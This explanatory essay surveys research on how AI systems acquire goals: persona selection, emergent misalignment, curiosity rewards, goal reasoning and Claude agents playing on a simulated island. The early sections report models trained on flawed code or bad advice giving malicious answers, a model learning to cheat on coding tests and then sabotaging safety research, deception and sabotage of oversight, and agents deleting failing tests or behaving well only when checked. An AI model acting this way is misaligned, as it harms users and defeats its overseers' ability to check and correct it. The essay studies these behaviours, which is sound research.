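Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that most of an assistant's apparent psychology comes from pretraining. To predict how a story continues, a network has to represent what the characters believe and want, so it learns to simulate many characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the goals that people notice in a chatbot belong to the Assistant rather than to the network that simulates it.

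According to the model, what a network learns from a training example depends on what sort of character would give that response to that request. A strict version treats training as updating on evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network gives odds of 1 to 99 that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would slip a security flaw into a program 90% of the time, and an honest one would do so by mistake 1% of the time. Training on one flawed program multiplies the odds by 90, which raises the probability of malice to about 48%, and a second raises it to about 99%. If the user had asked for a program with a flaw, both characters would have supplied one, and the odds would have stayed at 1 to 99.

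Marks and colleagues think the strict version is probably too strong, but they cite a range of evidence for the general picture. Features found in a network before post-training usually represent similar things afterwards. Keeman found that probes detected emotion equally well in base models and in versions trained to follow instructions, and takes this as support for the model. Researchers have trained a network on many statements saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the network to be Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

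### From bad code to bad character

The most striking evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated this at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on topics such as health, law and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. One version of GPT-4o, trained only on bad advice about cars, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice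 produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and every set of bad advice produced more than the flawed code did.

Models trained to imitate complete wrong answers may pick up a malicious tone along with the mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning, using only a score that was higher for wrong answers. Misalignment still spread beyond the subject of training. A single score contains far too little information to describe a malicious character, so the model could probably already produce one before this training. Some of its reasoning traces contained explicit references to a new role, such as a "bad boy" persona.

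The researchers looked for such a character inside GPT-4o by breaking its activity down into 2.1 million features and selecting the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after the harmful training. They steered the model with each of these and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to completely remove the misalignment caused by training on flawed code.

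Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four models with public weights. Steering individual features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that emergent misalignment varies a good deal between questions. They could use a network's activations before the narrow training to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

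Selection for reward alone doesn't easily explain these results, because threatening people was not rewarded in training. The results fit the persona selection model well, and they are also compatible with Turner's account if reward strengthened the computations for playing a villain. But they don't prove that the network adopts a whole character. The network could use a single feature for malice in simulating many characters, and strengthening that feature might make any of them nastier. The malicious answers also don't establish that the model has a lasting goal of harming people, because most of the questions required only a written answer.

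### Cheating with permission

Anthropic studied a more realistic kind of training in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* says learning to cheat on coding tasks made Claude sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination.

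Anthropic's remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to ask the model to cheat during training. The model then no longer expressed a desire for world domination. Cheating on request is not a sign of malice, just as a child who plays a bully in a school play need not become one. The persona selection model would also explain the result in The Decoder's headline, that strict instructions against cheating made matters worse, because cheating after being told not to suggests a worse character than cheating when nobody has mentioned it.

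OpenAI's results do not fully agree. Wang and colleagues trained a model that exploited weaknesses in real coding tasks, and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. The two companies used different models and training, so we can't assume that every model that learns to cheat on tests will become broadly misaligned.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the spread from cheating to misalignment and then tested the persona explanation more directly. Only models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, and inoculation prompts brought their misalignment scores close to those of models that had never cheated. The researchers then sought the same effect by training a model on documents that presented cheating as compatible with being a well-behaved assistant. The model expressed this belief much more often, even in a debate, and viewed its own cheating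 more favourably, but the belief did not protect it from misalignment.

This is a problem for a simple version of the persona selection model. The Pangolin experiment suggests that statements about an assistant can change its character, so a model that believes cheating is acceptable should not infer malice from cheating. A defender could say that the documents changed what the model says about cheating but not what it learns from cheating, and the word "shallow" in the title suggests something similar. But then the theory has to predict which beliefs will affect training. Inoculation prompts also have limits, since Anthropic found that longer training sometimes weakened their effect and that it is hard to predict which prompts will work best.

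### Does the character have all the goals?

The CoinRun network acquired a goal without being trained on stories or having any characters to draw on. Reinforcement learning has also produced superhuman chess and Go players without any human examples. Training can therefore create goal-directed behaviour that is not imitated from human text or play, and the question for language models is how much of their goal-directed behaviour arises this way.

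Marks and colleagues describe views ranging from the network as an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons to the network as something like an operating system, which runs the Assistant and has no aims. Between these is the possibility of a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to try one character after another until the user responded. The system as a whole would then have a drive towards engagement, even though none of the characters had it as a goal.

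An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows how hard it is to decide between these views. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message that promised it a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while the pretrained network behind it generally gave both results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences therefore seem to have affected the user's part of the text. That could mean that the network itself has preferences, or that post-training made it write like an author who arranges events to suit the main character. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence settles the matter.

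Proponents of the persona selection model expect that it may become less accurate as post-training grows, though they did not notice this happening in 2025. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more pessimistic about systems far more capable than people. It argues that such a system would not grow and learn as a human does, so starting with a humanlike character would not lead it to the values that people would reach.

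### Where the accounts predict different behaviour

These accounts overlap, and a single system could fit several of them. A character can have habits, and a learned optimiser can seek reward. But each suggests a different motive for the tax agent's deletion, and the differences would show in situations like these:

| What drives the deletion | Someone locks the test file | The agent learns that nobody will score this run or use it for training | The agent gets a task without tests |
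|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of deleting failing tests | Keeps trying to delete the test, or gives up | Deletes the test as usual | Works normally |
| A search for ways to have no failing tests | Finds another way to clear the list | Deletes the test as usual | Works normally |
| A desire for reward | Finds another way to score well | Has no reason to delete the test | Does whatever it expects to score best |
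| A long-term goal that requires influence | Finds another way to look successful | Deletes the test only if that still helps with the goal | Behaves well while it expects people to check |
| The character of a cheat | Cheats in some other way | Still cheats | Cuts corners or misleads people here too |

The unscored run is the most informative of these, but only if the agent believes that the run is unscored. An agent with a long-term goal might suspect a trap and behave exactly as it did in training. The task without tests best reveals a dishonest character, and it resembles the questions that Betley and colleagues asked a model after training it on flawed code.

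### Reconstructing a constitution

Some developers write a constitution for their models, a document that sets out the values a model should have and which of them should take priority. Training on such a document doesn't guarantee that the model will acquire those priorities, because several sets of motives may fit the same training. Inverse constitution learning, proposed in 2026, would infer a trained model's actual priorities from what it does, how it explains itself, and what happens inside the network. The method is modelled on inverse reinforcement learning but uses more kinds of evidence.

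The result would be a hierarchy, since a flat list of values does not show which takes priority when they conflict. Suppose that a model is both helpful and careful to avoid harm. Researchers would put it in many situations where helping could cause harm, increase the possible harm step by step, and record where it stops helping. They could then vary the cues about how likely the harm is, or about whether anyone is watching, and see whether this boundary moves. If it moves when the cues suggest that nobody is watching, the model was responding partly to supervision and not only to harm. Evidence from inside the network could help to distinguish motives that lead to the same boundary.

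Researchers have already built parts of this. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) estimated how much Google's Gemma-3-27B preferred each of 500 tasks, first as the ordinary assistant and then in each of 15 other characters. Instructions to play a character can change what the model prefers, so a reconstructed constitution might describe only one of a network's characters. A ranking of tasks also falls short of a constitution because it does not explain why the model prefers one task to another or which value would take priority in a new kind of conflict.

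Researchers following the proposal would also have to exclude misbehaviour that reflects no stable motive, as when a meaningless string of characters makes a model comply with a harmful request. The model's real priorities may also be hard to put into words. Its flattery, for instance, might depend on a mixture of seeking approval, following instructions and being unsure of the answer, and a short description would leave out how these interact. The proposal's advocates therefore want a representation built from features inside the network, with ordinary language used only for labels. They would judge this representation by whether it predicts what the model does in conflicts they had not used to build it.

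## How is curiosity built into a machine?

Researchers have tried to give machines curiosity on purpose, whereas the CoinRun agent's goal of running right was unintended. They use intrinsic rewards, which are based on the agent's own surprise, learning or control over its surroundings. These are usually meant to help the agent learn when rewards from the task itself are rare. An agent that earns a point only when it finds one object in a large maze may never find it by moving at random, and then training has no rewarded behaviour to strengthen. A reward for discovering things gives the agent feedback along the way.

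### Rewarding surprise

The simplest rule rewards an agent for predicting badly. The agent has a model that predicts what it will observe after an action, and its reward is the size of the error:

r = ‖ŝ − s′‖²

Here ŝ is the predicted observation and s′ is the actual one. Suppose a robot pushes a ball and predicts it will roll 10 cm, but it rolls 13 cm. The error is 3, and the reward is the square of that, 9. After some practice the robot predicts 12.8 cm, and the same push earns only 0.04, so the robot now does better by trying something else. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea back at least to a 1991 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

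Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors can be a problem because some errors never shrink. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak et al., 2017) describes an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. It cannot predict where each leaf will be, so it keeps earning reward for watching them, although the leaves make no difference to anything else it does.

To avoid this, they trained a network to look at the pictures before and after each step and work out which action the agent had taken. The movement of the leaves is no help with that task, so the network's summary of a picture tends to leave them out. The agent then predicts the summary of the next picture instead of the picture itself, and its reward is

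r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ(s′) is the summary, φ̂(s′) is the prediction of it, and η sets the scale. This deals with the leaves, but it fails when the agent can cause the randomness itself. If pressing a button switches a television to a random channel, the picture depends on the agent's action and is still unpredictable.

### Rewarding learning

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. A rule that rewards learning progress, which is the error before a visit minus the error after it, avoids the problem. Suppose a robot can watch a television that shows only static, or play with a toy that it can learn to predict. Its error on the static is always 1.0, so it makes no progress there. Its error on the toy starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.2, where it stays, so it makes progress on the toy until its error reaches 0.2.

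| Visit | Error on static | Progress on static | Error on toy | Progress on toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for error always chooses the static, because the static's reward of 1.0 is higher than the toy's ever is. A robot rewarded for progress chooses the toy for three visits. After that it has no reason to prefer either, so it will turn to anything else it can still learn. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes rewarding errors that shrink over time as the first proposed solution.

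The program has to keep a separate record of errors for each kind of situation. Otherwise, when a robot turned from the static to the toy, the program would count the drop in error from 1.0 to 0.8 as learning, even though the robot had learned nothing.

In a 2010 paper, Schmidhuber put the same idea in terms of compression. Suppose a program needs 1,000 bits to store what it has observed. If it then finds a regularity that lets it store the same observations in 400 bits, its reward is the 600 bits saved. The program gets no reward for static, which can't be compressed, or for a familiar pattern, which it has already compressed.

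In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) present a learning-progress system called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, which steers a robot towards situations that are neither too predictable nor too unpredictable. They tested it on a real robot on a play mat, an experiment they also describe with Andrew Whyte in *The Playground Experiment*. The robot's activities became more complex in a sequence that nobody had programmed. The sequence alone does not show how much the reward contributed, since a robot moving at random would also tend to manage easy actions before hard ones.

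Rewarding learning progress also has a limit that better measurement cannot remove, because many learnable facts are useless. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this the "curse of curiosity", in which an agent that gathers information indiscriminately may spend its whole life on things that don't matter. It quotes a remark from 1966 that losing all one's money and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if equally probable.

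### Rewarding control

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. For an agent in state s, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

The term I(A; S′ | s) is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, which is the number of bits the choice of action conveys about the next state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among its actions.

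If a robot on a grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, its five actions have five different results in an open cell, so its empowerment there is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. In the top left corner, walls block it from moving up or left, so those actions have the same result as staying. That leaves three distinct results, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. (The definition takes the maximum because a robot that chose evenly among all five actions there would stay put three times in five, and its choice would convey only 1.4 bits.) A robot rewarded for empowerment will therefore leave the corner. If its motors failed and moved it at random, it could still end up in five places from an open cell, but its empowerment would be zero because its choice would no longer affect which one.

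Looking only one step ahead can miss real control. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent that chooses 0 or 1 twice and then sees a 1 only if its choices differed. The first choice has no visible effect, and an observer can't infer anything about the result from the second without knowing the first. Each choice alone conveys zero bits, but the two together convey one.

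Empowerment handles static well, since nothing the robot does affects it. However, an agent may get stuck on anything that has many settings and is easy to control. A television with 100 channels and a reliable remote control provides log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of empowerment, far more than an open cell, and this value stays the same after the agent has seen every channel. Belikov compares this to people who cannot stop playing computer games.

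### Games without a score

The best-known tests of artificial curiosity used much simpler systems than today's. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as their only reward. The agents never received the game's score. The researchers also removed the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In some games, an agent rewarded only for staying alive will score well.

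The agents still outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games when they used Pathak and colleagues' kind of summary, and in 70% when the summary came from a random, untrained network. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the software running the game broke down.

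These agents were not rewarded for scoring points or staying alive, but seeking surprise often led them to do both. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of bricks gets more complicated as the ball removes more of them. When the agent loses all its lives, it goes back to a full wall it has seen many times, so it learns to keep the ball in play. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity so often raises the score because people design games to lead players from one new thing to the next. In games where curiosity did not raise the score, a curious agent could do worse than one that acted at random.

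The researchers also tested the noisy television in a maze of nine rooms. Without the television, an agent rewarded only for reaching the last room never found it, but agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the last room with enough training.

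### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player searches an underground maze for keys and treasure, and even a player who makes no mistakes takes hundreds of steps to get from one reward to the next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, attempted it with a new measure of surprise. They set up one network with random weights, f, and never trained it. They trained a second network, f̂, to reproduce the first one's output for each screen x that the agent saw. The agent's bonus was the second network's error:

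r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

One network produces an output for each screen, and a second network learns to predict that output. The second network's error is large for unfamiliar kinds of screen and shrinks as the agent sees more like them. The first network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the second has a right answer to learn. The agent does not have to guess what comes next, which may depend on chance.

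Agents trained with this bonus added to the game's score averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning method without a bonus. The best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. Even without access to the score, agents consistently found more than half of the rooms.

Agents with the older kind of bonus, for errors in predicting the next screen, averaged only 400 points and ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict whether one more step would take it through. Its prediction errors there kept earning the bonus, as they would in front of a noisy television, though nobody had planned this.

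The new bonus did not lead to long-range planning. To finish the first level, a player must save two keys for the last two doors and leave easier doors shut, even though opening them would bring an immediate reward. The agents did this only rarely, by accident. In another game, Pitfall!, they found no positive rewards.

### Why reward something other than success?

A designer who wants a high score in Montezuma's Revenge gets a higher one by rewarding the agent for novelty as well as for its score. In 2010 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg gave a general account of why this can happen. They distinguished the measure of an agent's success, set by a designer or by evolution, from the reward the agent learns from during its life. The best reward to learn from is the one that makes the agent most successful on average, and it may differ from the measure of success.

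Suppose a simulated animal lives for 100 days and its success is the number of nuts it eats. If it gets a reward only for eating, it has no feedback until it happens to open a shell, and it may die before that. If it also gets a small reward whenever it changes something about an object, it starts handling shells on the first day and eats more nuts over its life. It also spends time handling pebbles, which it can't eat. An animal that lived forever and could learn without limit would need the extra reward less.

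This account explains how evolution could produce creatures that explore without any thought of survival or offspring. It also implies that the best inner reward depends on the environment and on how the agent learns. The bonus that more than tripled scores in Montezuma's Revenge made little difference in the game Solaris. An inner reward that works well in one environment may lead an agent to the television in another.

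An observer trying to infer a system's motives therefore can't tell what it was rewarded for just from knowing what it was built or selected for. For example, someone who knew that the animal had evolved to eat nuts would have trouble explaining the pebbles.

### Curiosity since 2018

Later work has concentrated on separating surprise from learning, and on computing the difference cheaply. Elmoznino and colleagues use information gain as their ideal, which is how much an observation tells the agent about how its environment works. They prove that, on average,

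surprise = information gain + noise

where surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the agent's model gave to what happened. Suppose a robot finds a coin that has either two heads or two tails, and both are equally likely. The first toss has a surprise of 1 bit, all of it information, and later tosses have none. A coin that the robot knows to be fair also has a surprise of 1 bit, but all of it is noise, and this never stops. A robot rewarded for surprise will go on tossing the fair coin.

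Measuring learning progress usually requires retraining the agent's model after every observation, which is slow. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether an in-context learner could avoid this retraining. An in-context learner, such as a language model, uses its input to improve its predictions without any change to its weights. Their new reward compares how well the network predicts all later observations with and without a given observation in its input.

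They proved that no reward based on a limited number of such predictions can equal the information gain in every environment. But if each result depends only on the agent's latest action and on fixed hidden facts, as in many scientific experiments, their reward gets closer to the information gain as the trial gets longer.

One of their tests used Mastermind, in which a player guesses a hidden row of coloured pegs and learns how many are right. In the ordinary game, agents trained on surprise did about as well as agents trained directly on the task. The researchers then made one colour in each game "evil", so that any peg of that colour in a guess turned into a random colour before the agent got its feedback. In this version, agents trained on surprise did worse than random guessing, while those trained on the new reward or on learning progress still did well. These are small, artificial problems,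 and the researchers had already trained the network on many examples of each.

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues argue in *Agent-centric learning* (2025) that such rewards still tie an agent to its present environment. In the game Minecraft, an agent that seeks control over a forest might build a wooden fortress, which is useless once the agent moves to a desert. They propose instead measuring the agent's empowerment over its own knowledge, by how many different, predictable ways it could rework what it knows.

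Belikov doubts that any information-based reward can avoid every trap by itself, and suggests changing the environment. In one proposed experiment, predators hunt prey and every action uses energy. When a predator runs low on energy, its movements become weaker and less reliable, which lowers its empowerment. It should therefore learn to hunt before that happens, although it gets no reward for food. A second proposal gives each module of a network its own intrinsic reward, to see whether the modules take on different roles. In a third, an agent sets targets for its own movements. Belikov has published the designs but no results yet.

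### Could an observer recognise curiosity?

Random wandering is the easier alternative to rule out. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that acts at random gets out of the first room only once in several million steps, so one that regularly explores a dozen rooms is not wandering at random. In an open space, an observer could add a new object. A random walker would visit it no more often than any other spot, while a curious agent should go to it repeatedly and stop once it has learned what the object does.

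That change would cause errors in the simplest kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns each state a fixed reward. If a curious robot prefers the kitchen to the hall on Monday and the hall to the kitchen on Tuesday, fixed rewards can make both choices optimal only if they are equal for the two rooms. An observer who concluded that the robot was indifferent would miss the pattern. To find it, they would have to let the reward depend on what the robot had already learned.

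A hidden task is harder to rule out, because a curious agent can look as if it wants points, as the Breakout agent did. The two motives can be distinguished when scoring becomes repetitive, since an agent that wanted points would carry on. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained without the score sometimes collected many points by using objects in the game, but their scores did not stay high, because they had no incentive to continue once the results were familiar.

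Exploration can also serve a task, as when someone searches a house for their keys. An observer could put the keys in plain view and see whether the search stops. An observer who does not know what the agent is looking for could offer it two equally uncertain boxes, only one of which could be relevant to the suspected task. Curiosity gives the agent no reason to prefer that box. Zhou and colleagues point out that having more options helps with almost any goal, which makes empowerment especially easy to confuse with a hidden goal. A system that gathers access and resources may be following a reward for control, or it may need them for something else.

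Even the kind of curiosity is open to test. An observer could leave the agent with each of these objects and see what it does:

| Reward | Television showing static | Toy it has fully learned | Television with 100 channels and a reliable remote, fully learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Keeps watching | Leaves | Leaves |
| Learning progress | Soon leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Empowerment | Leaves | Stays only if nothing nearby offers more control | Keeps changing channels |

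Without such tests, observers may describe an agent as if it were a certain type of person. Once Burda and colleagues' agents in Montezuma's Revenge had collected the rewards they could reliably get, they often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. A person who did this would seem to be looking for thrills. The researchers tentatively suggest that the bonus stayed high because dangerous situations are hard to reach and so remained rare in the agents' experience.

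### Is a programmed reward a motive?

Curiosity would count as a drive, since it produces particular goals such as getting into the next room. But, as Turner argued about reward in general, writing a curiosity bonus into a program does not guarantee that the trained agent has that drive. The bonus might only have strengthened a habit of trying doors.

The case for calling a robot curious is stronger if it estimates how much it would learn from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The expected learning is then part of what causes the choice. Researchers could check this by altering the robot's records so that a toy it is playing with appears to offer nothing more to learn. If the robot then leaves the toy, the estimate was guiding its choice.

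Most of the agents in these experiments have no such step, and the bonus stops affecting them when training ends. An agent that had learned only a route through the rooms would then repeat it indefinitely, however familiar the rooms became.

Elmoznino and colleagues' agents are more interesting because they learn to explore in many environments and then have to explore a new one without further training. In one test, the agents chose where to measure an unknown function, and some areas gave much noisier readings than others. Agents trained on the new reward avoided those areas. They may have preferred informative measurements, but the noisy areas were in the same places in every trial, so the agents could simply have learned where not to go, as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. Moving the noisy areas would separate the two explanations. The Mastermind result is better evidence of a general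 tendency to seek information, because the evil colour changed from game to game, so the agents could not have memorised it.

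## Can a machine set goals of its own?

An agent can explore because of a curiosity reward without ever forming a goal. In other designs, forming a goal is a separate step that a programmer can point to in the code. The origin of a machine's goals is easiest to see in these designs, because each goal is a readable entry in memory.

### Goals that respond to events

*Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) describes two mechanisms that allow a processor that does one thing at a time to serve an organism with many needs in an unpredictable world. The first ends work on a goal so that no single goal monopolises the processor, as when a deer has drunk enough and starts to graze. The second interrupts current work when something urgent happens, as when the deer hears a wolf while drinking and runs. Simon thought this second mechanism had the properties people usually ascribe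 to emotion. The two mechanisms determine which need gets attention and when, but they don't create the needs.

Belief-desire-intention programs, which date from the late 1980s, add a step in which the program commits to a course of action. Such a program stores information about the world (its beliefs), outcomes it could pursue (its desires) and the courses of action it has committed to (its intentions). When new information arrives, it revises its beliefs, lists the options they leave open, filters these into intentions, and picks an action. It can therefore switch intentions without being told to, but its programmers normally supply the desires.

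Goal reasoning is the process by which agents "continually reason about the goals they are pursuing" and may change them as a result, according to a definition quoted in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026). *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes one such program, ARTUE, which responds to unexpected events by looking for an explanation and then working out which goal to pursue. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) describes what happens to a goal once it has been chosen, and tests its own system in simulated search and rescue.

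Suppose a rescue robot has the goal of searching the second floor of a building. Its plan predicts that the corridor will be at about 20°C, but its thermometer reads 60°C. The robot looks for a hidden fact that would explain this discrepancy, such as a fire behind the wall or a broken thermometer, and chooses the fire because a second thermometer agrees with the first. It then forms two possible goals, to put out the fire and to warn the rescue team. It can pursue only one at a time, so it selects the warning and plans to send it by radio. The radio fails, so it switches to a second plan and goes downstairs. It defers the search until the fire is out, and will drop the search if the floor collapses.

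An observer who saw only a robot turning back at a hot corridor might think it was protecting itself. The robot's records would show its real motive, much as Chalmers hopes a "thought log" would for a neural network. They would also show that the goal came from a rule somebody wrote connecting fires with warnings. If the building had flooded instead, a robot without a rule for floods might have formed no new goal. In *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules*, a human trainer can offer an alternative goal, and the system then changes its rules so that it makes the trainer's choice in similar situations. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that goal formulation in AI remains largely domain-specific.

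Such programs can put other considerations before a user's request. *R-HTN* (2026) contrasts "compliant" agents, which consider only the user's task, with agents that also check for conditions such as entering a forbidden red zone. One kind of checking agent detects the problem only once it is inside the zone. Another predicts several steps ahead that it will enter, and a third changes its plan to avoid the zone while still reaching the user's goal.

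### Agents that practise their own goals

A robot with no rules about fires or floods could still set its own goals, as children do when they try to stack one more block. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) call agents "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", if they generate and pursue their own goals and learn to achieve them. An autotelic agent gets its reward for achieving a goal it has set itself. Agents that seek surprise or novelty do not qualify, because they need not represent any goal.

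Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, g = (z<sub>g</sub>, R<sub>g</sub>), where z<sub>g</sub> is a compact description of the goal and R<sub>g</sub> is a function that measures progress towards it. Suppose a robot arm can push a cube around a table that is 100 cm square. One possible z<sub>g</sub> is the point (30, 70), and R<sub>g</sub> could be 1 if the cube ends up within 5 cm of that point and 0 otherwise. If the cube stops at (33, 74), it is exactly 5 cm away and the robot has succeeded. The robot can use R<sub>g</sub> to check its own success, unlike an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning, which receives rewards but has no access to the function that computes them.

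The robot can generate a goal by picking two random numbers between 0 and 100, but many of these goals would teach it nothing. One way to select useful goals is for the robot to measure its learning progress on each part of the table. Suppose its success rate has risen from 95% to 96% for points close to the arm and from 20% to 45% for points in the middle, but has stayed at 0% for points out of reach. It should then practise on the middle of the table, where its skill is growing fastest. The policy takes the goal as an input alongside the current situation, so a single network can learn to reach many different points. After training, the robot has a set of skills that it can use by specifying a goal.

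Such a robot chooses where to push the cube, but it can't decide to stack cubes or leave the table, because its designers defined a goal as a point. Designers can allow a wider range of goals by defining a goal as a picture of the desired result, or as a sentence such as "find a red object or a wooden one". Colas and colleagues add that engineers can often make an agent autotelic by moving the process that generates goals inside it. Random numbers that had counted as the experimenter's goals would then count as the agent's own. That is a reasonable way to classify designs, but it means we can infer little from the label "autotelic" about how much an agent contributed to its goals.

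### Language models that write their own tasks

Language models removed the need to define the possible goals in advance, because a model can propose any task it can describe. The best-known early example is Voyager, a 2023 system that played Minecraft. Its software prompted a language model to propose the next task and stored the code for skills that worked so the agent could reuse them.

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, tried something similar on an ordinary computer. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, tools to list, read and write files, and prompted it to write a task before each run and then carry it out. A file served as its memory between runs. When nobody suggested a task, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for square numbers. These are common exercises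 in the text that language models learn from, so the choices are better evidence of what the training data contained than of the agent's interests.

The agent explored its files only if the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often reread the same ones. It repeated tasks when it failed to record that it had done them. Nachkov and colleagues got the most varied tasks by encouraging it to store each task with its actions and their outcome. The agent adjusted its choices when a user asked for more novelty, but did not save the request, so the effect soon wore off. It also failed to recognise the source code in its folder as its own. These are a few qualitative observations of one small model, and larger models might behave differently.

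### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put Claude Opus 4.7 in control of a body on a simulated island with no score and no way to win. The researchers, at MIT, used the coding assistant Claude Code without changing the program or the network. The island has platforms of different heights, including a tall column called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent receives a text description of every object and can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things.

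Thirteen agents, all named Eko, each spent thirty hours alone on the island. The first message was just "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, the software replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Every hour the island returned to its original state and the agent lost its conversation, but the agent kept a folder of its own notes, with one file for events and one for knowledge. In earlier trials without these resets, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

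The agents built towers, climbed, drew patterns with the cubes, invented sports and ran experiments. Eight reached the top of the Spire, one in its second hour and another in its last. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, lost the ring in the sea and built a heart in its memory. It used the ring as a basketball hoop in a later session and bowled the rock at a triangle of cubes. Some agents rested, answering the automatic message with only a full stop.

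Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs that scholars associate with play in people and animals:

- The agents made up unnecessary rules. Agent 1 surrounded a structure with eight cubes and tried to hop around the whole circle without touching the ground.
- They returned to old activities in new forms. Agent 12 drew a figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its notes each time for a shape it had not yet made.
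- They engaged in make-believe. Agent 10 arranged twelve cubes as a clock face and, at 16:00, stood at four o'clock as the hour hand.
- They pursued goals for no further purpose and changed or abandoned them freely.

For the last sign, the researchers describe agent 10's juggling. It recorded 50 throws and catches of two cubes, then noticed that all 50 had taken 2.4 seconds in total, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. It had been grabbing the cubes again just after letting go. It cancelled the record, added pauses and managed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. Its notes file included an instruction to correct a disproven belief immediately, which may explain part of this, but no instruction to go back and juggle properly.

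A language model did most of the classifying. The researchers gave it definitions of the four signs and asked for an exhaustive list, which recalls the second group in Heider and Simmel's study, who described the shapes as people because they had been told to. But the judge could also report finding nothing, and it had to base every episode on something the agent did, not just said. It scored Opus about five times as high as Haiku, a smaller Claude model, even though the researchers had removed the models' names.

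### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, the researchers gave each agent four tasks, with an hour for each on a fresh island. They gave the same tasks to thirteen new agents, identical except that their notes were blank.

| Task | Agents with 30 hours of notes | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 62% built more than two; the most was 16 | 15% built more than two; the most was 6 |
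| Put objects on top of the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
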